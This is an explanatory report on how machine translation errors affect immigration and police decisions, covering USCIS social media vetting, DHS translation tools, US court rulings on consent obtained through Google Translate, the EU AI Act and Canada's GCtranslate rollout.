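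ProPublica showed how unreliable Google Translate can be by having language professors run casually written tweets through it and compare the results with their own readings. Mustafa Menai, who teaches Urdu at the University of Pennsylvania, translated part of one tweet as "I have been spanked a lot and have also gathered a lot of love", meaning from the writer's parents. Google's version was "The beating is too big and the love is too windy", which any officer would recognize as faulty.

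The other tweet was a Persian joke about senior Iranian officials whose close relatives live in the West. It showed members of Iran's elite raising their hands, with the caption "Whose child lives in America?" Microsoft translated the caption as "Who is the American?", which reads so normally that a reviewer would have no reason to suspect a missing joke. Google's translation was "When will you taste America?" The English is odd, but above a picture of Iranian officials it could pass for a taunt, much as the bulldozer made "hurt them" more believable. A reviewer could then mistake someone mocking Iran's rulers for one of their supporters.

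An officer who tried both services on the Persian tweet would see that they disagreed and might call a translator. However, the manual advises using one of the free services, not comparing them.

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, told ProPublica that nobody can rely on machine translation for anything subtle, because it might make "grotesque errors". An officer is most likely to catch grotesque errors, however. The officer would probably request a translator after reading "The love is too windy", but probably not after reading "Who is the American?", which looks like an ordinary question.

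ProPublica's examples are too few to give an error rate, and current software would probably translate both tweets much better. But better software doesn't improve an officer's judgement about when to ask for help. Suppose that in every 1,000 posts, older software garbles 100 and mistranslates another 20 into smooth English, while newer software garbles 5 and mistranslates 10 into smooth English. Total errors fall from 120 to 15, but the share an officer could notice, the garbled posts, falls from 83 to 33 percent.

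### What USCIS found in its own pilots

USCIS began testing social media checks in 2015. In an undated draft review of one pilot, the agency concluded that automatic translation "was not sufficient", according to ProPublica. In a separate review from June 2016, it reported that two cases with potentially damaging posts had required native Arabic and expertise in the region's culture, religion and terrorism. The Daily Beast published both reviews in January 2018.

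The terms of the records request suggest that the manual dates from after October 2017. If so, USCIS was recommending free translation tools more than a year after its June 2016 review.

The June 2016 finding also requires more than an accurate translation. A translator could correctly translate a prayer for martyrs and still not know whether the person who posted it was praising an armed group or mourning a cousin, because people in some communities use the same words for both.

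Most of what USCIS learned remains secret. USCIS (2020) released 148 pages to the American Civil Liberties Union but blacked out parts of 140 of them, often everything but the headings. One document is a 13-page review, dated 2 June 2016, of a pilot using a tool from the Pentagon agency DARPA. Little is visible beyond the title and an opening statement that USCIS had run several pilots to find out whether social media could help it screen refugees. If this is the review with the finding about Arabic, as the date suggests, the agency withheld a conclusion that had been public for two years.

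The readable passages suggest that the pilots were fairly loose. In March 2016, USCIS described one as an "open-ended exploration with very flexible research parameters", in which the team revised its procedures as it went. In pilots on people who had entered the country on fiancé visas, officers tried searching by hand, using a program's scores to choose cases for manual review, and using another program to filter posts by location and keyword. A keyword filter works on foreign-language posts only if someone supplies keywords in that language or the software translates the posts first, but USCIS blacked out the details.

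According to HSToday, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general criticised the lack of criteria for judging whether the pilots had succeeded, and concluded that they would be of limited use in planning a larger programme. "Not sufficient" was therefore probably a judgement by officers who had struggled with the translations rather than a measured error rate, which makes it hard to know what the finding implies for current software. Newer systems may well be good enough for tasks that the 2015 and 2016 ones could not do, but USCIS has published no standard for them to meet.

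### How a post can count against an applicant

USCIS has stated that it will not deny a refugee resettlement on the basis of social media information "by itself". This should prevent a refusal where a mistranslated post is the only thing against the applicant, but the post could still lead to a refusal when combined with other concerns.

Suppose that, based on everything else in a file, the odds that an applicant is hiding support for an armed group are 1 to 10, or about 9 percent. The officer then finds a post that looks violent and judges that a supporter would be 20 times as likely as anyone else to write it. That raises the odds to 2 to 1, or about 67 percent. If the post is actually a mistranslated joke that anyone might have made, it isn't evidence of support, and the probability is still about 9 percent. A refusal would be consistent with the agency's assurance because the officer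 considered the whole file, but without the post, the applicant would have been admitted.

Court filings from a lawsuit over social media surveillance show how officers were to use posts. *U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services Refugee Social Media Vetting Expansion* (Taylor and Rodríguez, 2016), a memo to the homeland security secretary, set out plans for officers to review more refugees' accounts manually, with some help from software. The same court exhibit includes an October 2017 draft guide for the USCIS directorate that handles applications at field offices. The draft warns that dialect, slang, sarcasm and ambiguity can make posts hard to understand in context, and advises officers that social media results should generally not be the sole basis for a final decision.

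Under the draft, a fraud and security officer examines the applicant's accounts and prepares a report for the officer who decides the case. The report must include screenshots, a description of the account, and an analysis of why a post may be damaging. The required contents don't include who or what translated the post. The deciding officer could therefore read an analysis of a machine translation without knowing that no speaker of the language had seen the original.

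The applicant may be the first person in the process who can read the post. Under the draft, an officer must raise a post with the applicant, in an interview or in writing, and consider the answer before using it as evidence. Asking the writer about a post is a real protection, and it is how the Israeli police discovered their mistake. But the officer may describe the post instead of showing it. An applicant told that he once wrote about hurting people may not realize that the officer means a good-morning greeting from three years ago.

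A mistranslated post can also harm an applicant indirectly, by making him seem dishonest. Under the draft, an applicant can be refused for failing to explain a conflict between his testimony and his posts on an important point. Suppose a photographer testifies that he has never fired a gun, but the software translates his post about filming a wedding as one about shooting at a wedding. If he can't explain the contradiction, the officer may stop believing the rest of his testimony. The official reason for the refusal would then be his credibility, and the translation might not be mentioned.

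Officers cannot contact a post's author online to ask what a puzzling phrase means. A 2018 Homeland Security privacy form, in the same exhibit as Taylor and Rodríguez's memo, bars fraud and security officers from communicating with users or even "liking" a comment. They must print and save any post they use, which should preserve the original wording for a translator unless the website had automatically translated the page before the officer printed it.

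### How many posts would need a translator

The exhibit includes an undated tally of results from an unidentified set of social media checks. Officers recorded potentially damaging information in 17 cases, none in 2,474, and "maybe" in 8. The 17 cases and the 8 uncertain ones together make up 1 percent of the 2,499 cases.

When findings are this rare, even a tiny error rate in the translation software can matter. Suppose an officer reads 100 foreign-language posts for each applicant, and the software makes one harmless post in 10,000 look threatening. About one applicant in 100 would have a post that looked threatening only because of the translation. Among 2,499 applicants that is about 25, the same as the number of definite and possible findings in the tally combined. The findings in the tally were not necessarily wrong, since many of the posts may have been in English and "potentially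 damaging" covers fraud as well as violence.

The low number of findings also means that USCIS could have had a language-qualified reader check the original of every foreign-language post before an officer held it against someone. If 1 percent of the 11,740 screenings in the 2018 fiscal year produced a finding, there would have been about 117 findings, or two or three a week. Officers would not have had to guess which translations were unreliable.

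Such a rule would protect applicants from false alarms, though it would not catch missed threats.

### Tools in use in 2025 and 2026

Homeland Security used AI more for law enforcement than for anything else in 2025, according to *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (Nextgov, 2026), which covers the department's January 2026 inventory of its AI uses. One inventory entry, DHS's *Open Source and Social Media Analysis*, describes NexisXplore (also spelled NexusXplore), a tool that Customs and Border Protection uses to look for threats and for reasons not to admit a traveller. The tool translates text and recognises images, so officers no longer have to paste posts into a website.

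Customs and Border Protection began using the tool on 1 January 2025. In the inventory a year later, the department classed it as "high-impact" but still listed testing before deployment, an impact assessment, independent review and operator training as "in progress". An appeals process was in place.

DHS names only one possible harm, that the AI could mislabel an object. The department adds that a law enforcement officer reviews all results and that they are only one part of the information about a traveller. An officer who looks at a photograph can see that the software has mistaken a broom for a rifle, but is unlikely to notice a mistranslation of a Pashto post without reading Pashto, and the entry does not require reviewers to know the language. The vendor trained the software on many kinds of language to avoid bias against particular groups, but the department gives no accuracy figure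 for any of them.

Customs and Border Protection has also used Babel, which appeared in the department's 2024 inventory, as Immigration Impact reported. *Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in U.S. Immigration Adjudications*, a client alert from the law firm Cozen O'Connor, calls the tool Babel X and adds that it analyses sentiment. Brookings' *How tech powers immigration enforcement* mentions Babel and separate translation services. It is unclear whether NexisXplore is replacing Babel or the agency uses both.

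USCIS now has an AI service that translates foreign-language documents into English almost instantly, according to the law firm Cozen O'Connor. This service may have replaced free translation websites for some purposes. The firm does not name the software, and it is unclear whether USCIS uses it for social media posts.

The agency also still pays for human help. HigherGov's *Foreign Language Translation Service Contract* (2025) describes a planned USCIS contract for interpretation and translation by telephone and video, to support the same directorate as the 2017 draft guide. An officer couldn't read a post in an unfamiliar script aloud to a telephone interpreter, but an interpreter on a video call could read it from the screen in seconds, so many offices may already have a way to check an alarming post.

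Less is public about the consular officers who decide visas abroad. The State Department's chatbot, StateChat, has roughly 58,000 users, FedScoop reports. Consular officers use it to interpret policy guidance, draft messages and analyse cables, according to Mondaq's *The US Government's Expanding Use of AI in Immigration Adjudications*. GovCIO's *State Explores How AI Aids Diplomatic Processes* describes another of the department's tools, a research assistant that helps staff translate for annual reports on subjects such as religious freedom. None of these accounts shows consular officers using a general chatbot to translate applicants' posts, though an officer who has one could easily do so. Consular officers may need software less than their colleagues in the United States, because many work alongside local staff who speak the language.

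Guidance that the public can't read could require someone who speaks the language to confirm an alarming post. In early 2020, USCIS had a guide to using social media in refugee cases. The released copies consist mostly of a sentence about its purpose, a section on whom to contact, and blacked-out pages. The agency withheld the rest as information about law enforcement techniques or as internal deliberation. Releasing a rule that a translator must confirm every alarming post seems less likely to help someone evade vetting than releasing a list of the languages for which USCIS lacks translators.

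Without such a rule, USCIS would ask more of applicants than of its own officers, since applicants must include a certified translation with any foreign-language document they submit.

### More posts to read, and harder judgements

Officers have far more foreign-language text to review than when USCIS wrote the manual. The State Department began asking most visa applicants for their social media names in 2019. In March 2025, USCIS proposed to collect them on nine forms, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USCIS proposes to collect social media identifiers on certain forms* (2025). One is the follow-to-join petition for relatives of refugees and asylees. In December 2025, the agency opened a vetting centre that uses AI and re-examines applications already approved, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USCIS announces new vetting center* (2025). The law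 firm Fredrikson says USCIS reported in March 2026 that it had increased social media vetting.

Officers also now have to answer harder questions from these posts. In August 2025, the Trump administration told USCIS officers to treat "anti-American" views and activity by certain applicants as an "overwhelmingly negative factor" that could justify a refusal, CBS News reports. Joseph Edlow, the agency's director, said the effort relies primarily on social media screening.

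An officer looking for a threat can start with words such as "bomb" or "kill", but to identify a view, the officer has to work out whether the writer is praising, quoting or mocking somebody, and translations are bad at preserving that. Experienced intelligence analysts often misjudged the attitude of Persian commenters from a translation, and their mistakes had no consequences for the commenters. An officer could similarly misjudge the Persian joke about officials' children, because the translations kept "America" and lost the mockery.

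### Asylum seekers' statements

Machine translation can also enter an asylum case through the applicant's own account of why they fled. An applicant who writes in Dari and uses software to translate the statement may be unable to read the English version, and the officer who reads it doesn't know what the original said. Unlike an official examining a seized phone, the officer can ask the writer what they meant, but has reason to ask only if something in the English raises a question.

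*Faulty translations jeopardize asylum applications*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes people whose cases suffered because of mistranslated statements. In one case, the translation used "boss" where the applicant meant "father". The original may have been the Spanish *jefe*, which means "boss" but which some speakers also use for their fathers. If an applicant had fled a violent father, the error would turn the account into a complaint about an employer, which might not qualify for asylum. An officer would have little reason to question the sentence, because it would still be good English and bosses can be violent too.

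The article also covers a Brazilian applicant whom authorities detained. It explains that translation of speech can be less accurate when the training recordings did not include the speaker's accent.

These cases don't show how common such harm is. Few cases would be discovered, since an applicant who can't read the English statement may never learn that it was wrong.

Even small translation errors can damage an asylum case, because officers often judge applicants' truthfulness by comparing what they said at different times. Suppose a written statement contains 50 details that will come up again at the interview, and the software translates each one correctly 99 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.99^50, or about 61 percent. Nearly four in ten truthful applicants would have at least one false contradiction in their file. Many of these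 would be trivial, such as a wrong month, but an officer who already has doubts may not see them as trivial.

A good human interpreter at the interview can make a machine translation error look like a change in the applicant's story. If software translated "father" as "boss" in the written statement and the interpreter correctly says "father", the applicant seems to have changed the account. An officer who knew that software had translated the statement could ask to see the original word, but one who didn't know would more likely ask the applicant to explain the change. The applicant, who said "father" both times, wouldn't know what the officer meant.

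## Rules requiring a human translator, and ways to contest a mistranslation

Few rules require someone who knows the language to read a message before officials act on it. The strictest cover documents that people submit to an agency and reports that intelligence analysts write. American police and immigration officers can often act on a machine translation first, leaving a court or the person affected to find any mistakes.

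### When a language-qualified reader has to step in

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) requires a human translator from the start. Its *General Evidentiary Standards* (2025) forbids staff to use websites or phone apps to translate foreign-language documents, most of which concern a claimant's age, a death or a family relationship. The agency explains that a literal translation may not match what a phrase means to the people who use it. Staff must look for an authorised translator in their own office, then their region, then the rest of the agency, before turning to outsiders such as universities or church groups.

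US intelligence agencies do the check later, after triage but before anyone writes a report. Martindale and Carpuat describe this as a practice, not a written rule, so an agency short of linguists could relax it fairly easily.

The Israeli military requires an Arabic speaker to review intelligence used to identify a target, so the check comes just before the military acts. In the American traffic stops described below, the check came only afterward, when interpreters or judges examined what the police had done.

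An early check prevents more harm, because a recorded flag can reach other officers who don't know that it came from a machine translation, but it also takes more of a linguist's time. The invented agency has 100,000 messages and 309 flags, of which 200 are correctly translated jokes and song lyrics. At five minutes a message, a linguist would need about 8,300 hours to read everything and 26 hours to read the flagged messages. If an official first removed 80 percent of the jokes and lyrics, the linguist would need only 12 hours. The time saved is a good reason to let officials sort first, provided that they mark each flag as unverified until the linguist has read the original.

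### Certified translations for applicants, free tools for officers

US immigration law sets stricter translation requirements for applicants than for the officers who judge them. Under 8 CFR 103.2(b)(3) (eCFR, *Submission and adjudication of benefit requests*), anyone who submits a foreign-language document to USCIS must include a full English translation. The translator must certify that the translation is complete and accurate, and that they are competent to make it.

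This rule doesn't cover a post that an officer finds online, because nobody has submitted it. Under the USCIS manual for follow-to-join refugees, the officer decides whether to request a translator. An applicant who submits a letter in Somali from his mother must include a certified translation, but an officer who finds the same words on Facebook can paste them into Google Translate.

The difference makes some sense, because applicants have to prove their case and might be tempted to alter a translation in their favor. A certificate identifies a person who has vouched for the translation and can answer questions about it, though it doesn't guarantee that the translation is correct. The regulation doesn't mention software, so a competent translator could presumably correct a machine translation and certify the result.

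The immigration courts have a separate rule, 8 CFR 1003.33, which requires a translation and a signed certification for a foreign-language document offered in a proceeding, according to EditFast's *Immigration Law Editing and Proofreading Services*. This rule should bind the government's lawyers as well as the immigrant's. If it does, a post that an officer had read only through a free translation website would need a human translator's signature before the government could use it in court.

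### When police asked for consent through an app

American judges have ruled on cases in which police used translation apps to ask drivers for permission to search their cars. In September 2017, Kansas state trooper Ryan Wolting stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora because his car's registration was suspended. Wolting knew no Spanish and Cruz-Zamora knew little English, so Wolting typed questions into Google Translate on his laptop and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish from the screen. Wolting then searched the car and found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

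In *United States of America v. Omar Cruz-Zamora* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas had to decide whether the driver had agreed to the search. Wolting testified that he had typed either "Can I search the car?" or "Can I search your car?" Google translated the first as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" *Buscar* usually means to look for something, and the reverse translation discussed in an interpreter's testimony was "Can I find the car?"

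According to one of the two professional interpreters who testified, the driver said nine times that he did not understand. Just before he supposedly consented, he was still struggling with a question. Wolting typed something else, and the driver answered "Yeah…yeah. Go. Yes." Nobody had kept a record of what Wolting typed, so the judge could not tell what the driver was agreeing to.

The judge excluded the drugs from evidence because the government had not proved consent. He also rejected its argument that Wolting had relied on the software in good faith. In his view, an officer might reasonably use Google Translate to learn a driver's name or destination, but not to obtain consent to an otherwise illegal search, especially when better options were available. Wolting agreed that a live translator would have been more reliable, but he had not known he could use one.

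Wolting had trusted the translations because the driver's answers seemed appropriate. An official reading a translated conversation makes the same kind of judgement, but a reply can seem appropriate even when the person answering misunderstood the question.

The government objected that someone who knows no Spanish can't check a live interpreter either. That is true, but an interpreter can notice that a driver is confused, ask what he means, and later testify about the words they used. In a similar 2017 Texas case, *United States v. Salas Antuna*, a federal court accepted an officer's reliance on Google's translation, "Puedo buscar". The Kansas judge distinguished that case partly because the Texas officer had also asked in English, and the driver had responded by opening the trunk.

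The Pennsylvania case began in December 2018, when state trooper Jeremy Hoy stopped Vismani Carmenates. They spoke by passing a phone with Google Translate between them. As Dubow (2021) recounts in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Vismani Canales Carmenates*, the app left many of the driver's answers untranslated and turned others into nonsense, including a sentence about a bear, a suitcase and a coat. Hoy asked to "see" Carmenates's luggage, and Carmenates said yes. Hoy then pointed to a duffel bag and gestured for him to open it. The bags held about 39 pounds of marijuana.

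Carmenates testified that he thought Hoy only wanted to see the luggage. The state's Superior Court withdrew a 2020 decision by some of its judges that had found the consent valid, and upheld the exclusion of the marijuana. Judge Dubow stressed that Hoy hadn't offered the Spanish consent form he had in his car. She also criticised him for using "see" instead of a clearer word such as "search". A perfect translation would have kept that ambiguity, so the case is only partly about the software's mistakes.

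In *United States v. Ramirez-Mendoza* (2021), a federal court in Pennsylvania found Google Translate insufficient for obtaining a driver's consent to a search, but upheld the search under a rule that allows some vehicle searches without a warrant or consent. The case note *M.D.Pa.: Google Translate is not constitutionally sufficient to attempt to get consent* summarises the ruling. A person accused over a mistranslated message could similarly prove the error and still lose because of other evidence.

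All of these rulings concern consent to a search, where the court asks whether the driver understood the officer. In a case about a translated message, the court would have to ask whether the officer understood the author, and whether any mistake was reasonable. A judge might find the mistake reasonable if the English translation contained a clear threat and the officer had minutes to act, but it would be harder to excuse if the officer had a week and never called a linguist.

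In the Carmenates case, the prosecution argued that the defendant could no longer question Google Translate's reliability because he had withdrawn an objection to admitting its output. Dubow answered in the ruling that whether a court may hear evidence and how much weight it deserves are separate questions. By the same reasoning, a defendant could challenge the accuracy of a machine-translated message even after a court had admitted it.

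### Translation under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act lists many uses of AI in policing and migration as high-risk, including systems that help officials examine asylum and visa applications. It exempts some systems that do only preparatory work, and recital 53 gives translating initial documents as an example.

The exemption makes sense for software that does preparatory work, such as helping a clerk send a birth certificate to the right department. In a threat review, though, the translation may be nearly all the evidence the official has, so the same software could largely determine the outcome. A tool that also profiles people can't use the exemption, so one that translates posts and scores their authors might count as high-risk. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

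Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on it. A reviewer who can't read the original language can override a translation but usually won't know when to. Article 14 does not expressly require the reviewer to read that language, although a regulator could argue that interpreting a translated threat correctly requires someone who can.

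For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, the Act requires two people to confirm a match, with possible exceptions in policing and migration. This can work for faces because both people can look at the original photographs, but two officials who cannot read a message's language cannot check the translation against the original.

In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties for policing and migration to December 2027.

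### What governments tell their own staff

Most official advice on machine translation is about text governments write rather than text they read. In the United States, the Justice Department withdrew its 2002 guidance on serving people with limited English in April 2025, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*. In July the department urged agencies to consider offering some services only in English and to save money with machine translation. It promised new guidance within 180 days.

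The Justice Department's July memo encourages "responsible use" of AI to communicate with people who know little English, according to Slator's *US DOJ Urges Cuts to ‘Non-Essential Language Services’*. Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* (2025) describes the memo as part of an effort to reduce services the department considers non-essential. Yet a federal resource on digital.gov advised agencies to have a competent human translator check every translation, according to an excerpt in beSpacific's repost of the Nextgov article. That advice would protect people who read translated leaflets about benefits, but it appears in a guide to translation technology, not in a rule for officers reviewing foreign-language posts.

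Canada went further in June 2026, when it began deploying the translation tool GCtranslate across the federal public service after a pilot in seven departments and agencies, according to the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026). The tool is for routine content and supports the use of English and French. The Office of the Chief Information Officer of Canada's *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate* makes it the default AI translation tool wherever it is available.

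Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GCTranslate presentation* generally advises Canadian staff to decide whether they need a professional translator by considering what an error could do. Parks Canada's *Discover GCtranslate* (2026) strongly recommends consulting the government's Translation Bureau where errors could affect safety or create legal risks. The bureau is stricter about publicly available tools. Its *Using new language technologies and machine translation* recommends them only if, among other conditions, any errors would have no consequences.

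An official who can't read a message can still apply this test. Under the bureau's advice, an officer could not rely on a free website alone to justify an arrest.

By November 2026, GCtranslate had made many errors in its first six months, according to MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (2026). English and French are among the easiest languages for translation software, and Parks Canada notes that the developers trained GCtranslate only on Translation Bureau content. Any tool used across a public service will make many errors even if its error rate is low, so the number of errors doesn't show that GCtranslate is a poor tool. Many public servants in Canada can recognise bad French, but the same number of errors in Pashto might go unnoticed in an office where nobody reads it.

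### Linguists are scarce and make mistakes

The main objection to requiring a linguist is that there are too few linguists, and governments may soon have fewer. Canada's Translation Bureau plans to shed 339 employees over five years through retirements and resignations, according to The Canadian Press' *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau* (2026). In its plan, the bureau cites falling demand as departments turn to free websites or buy their own AI tools. The official languages commissioner, Kelly Burke, responded that a qualified professional needs to be involved to avoid errors.

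The Logic's *Ottawa rushes to build its own AI translator* explains that Canadian public servants who use the bureau's self-service machine translation tool can ask for a human review, which adds to translators' workloads. An agency that cut its linguists because it had software, then required human review of the software's output, could soon have a backlog.

The shortage of linguists is a strong argument against having them read everything, but not against having them read the few messages that officials want to act on. SSA manages to use human translators for thousands of claims a year, partly by keeping a national database of staff who can translate. Its documents are easier to translate than slang, and its deadlines are looser than those in a threat investigation, but police forces could share linguists in the same way.

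Emergencies need an exception. If an officer believes an attack is due that night and cannot reach a linguist, the officer may have to act on the machine translation. The officer could begin with steps that are easy to reverse, such as sending a patrol to the supposed target, and keep looking for a linguist. If the police arrest the author, they should have a language-qualified reader see the original before deciding to keep holding him.

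The other objection is that linguists make mistakes too. In the Kansas case, two professional interpreters disagreed about the driver's "¿Cómo?" One translated it as "how", while the other said it could also mean "what do you mean?", which makes his confusion much clearer. SSA has a unit with final authority over conflicting translations of the same document, which suggests that its translators sometimes disagree.

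Israeli police arrested the poet Dareen Tatour, a Palestinian citizen of Israel, in 2015 over a poem and other posts. Prosecutors relied on a Hebrew translation of the poem by a police officer who was not a professional translator, and the defence called an expert who disputed it. A court convicted her in 2018. In 2019, an appeals court overturned the conviction for the poem but upheld the rest. Unlike in the Beitar Illit arrest, someone who knew Arabic had read the words, but knowing a language doesn't qualify a person to settle what a political poem means.

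A linguist who makes mistakes can still be useful. In the invented agency, without the jokes and lyrics, a linguist who wrongly confirmed a fifth of the false threats would raise the share of real threats from 8 to about 30 percent.

Requiring a human translator helps less if the translator makes the same mistakes as the software. The Logic reports that Canada's bureau translators already use commercial machine translation. A hurried translator who corrects a machine draft may miss an error that sounds plausible.

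### What a person needs to contest a mistranslation

A person can't correct a mistranslation without knowing that an official is relying on it. Under 8 CFR 103.2(b)(16), USCIS must tell applicants of damaging information they don't know about and let them rebut it before a refusal. This rule should cover mistranslated posts, because someone who wished his friends a good morning doesn't know that the government thinks he threatened them, even if an officer might argue that he knows what he posted.

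He also needs the original words. According to USCIS's alert *Derogatory Information Unknown to the Benefit Requestor* (2025), officers generally disclose such information in a detailed description. That description may not be enough for him to recognise a mistranslated post. The alert also cites *Zerezghi v. USCIS*, a 2020 appeals court decision on family petitions, which it says called for either "specific, rebuttable details" or the underlying document. When a post has been mistranslated, the detail he can rebut is its original wording.

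When officers can't disclose the information, the alert allows them to try to get it from the applicant by asking questions. If a message were mistranslated as a threat, an applicant who truthfully denied ever threatening anyone online would seem to be lying.

In its *Comment to Policy Manual Changes* (2025), the Immigrant Legal Resource Center, an advocacy group, objected to the new policy, arguing that the regulation allows secrecy only for classified information, while the alert also mentions privacy laws and agreements with other agencies. The regulation's exceptions do concern classified information, though a privacy statute could impose its own limits. None of these grounds is a good reason to withhold a public post from the person who wrote it.

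The applicant needs the English version too, so that a translator can show where it differs from the original. Knowing which tool produced it and when also helps, because software changes and the same tool can translate a message differently from one run to the next. An officer could save all of this in one screenshot.

Whether a missing record helps or harms a person depends on who has the burden of proof. In Kansas the government had to prove consent, so the lack of a record of the typed questions helped the driver. USCIS applicants have to prove that they are eligible, so an applicant may be unable to show that the officer misunderstood a post if nobody saved the original.

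An applicant has at most 30 days to answer a notice that USCIS intends to deny his application, and USCIS can't extend the deadline. He has to submit all of his evidence together. If that includes the original post, he needs a certified translation of it, even if the officer used a free website to translate it.

These rules apply to USCIS, not to the consular officers who decide visas abroad. Refugees can ask for a review if the United States refuses them, but advocates told ProPublica that refugees typically learn little about why they were refused.
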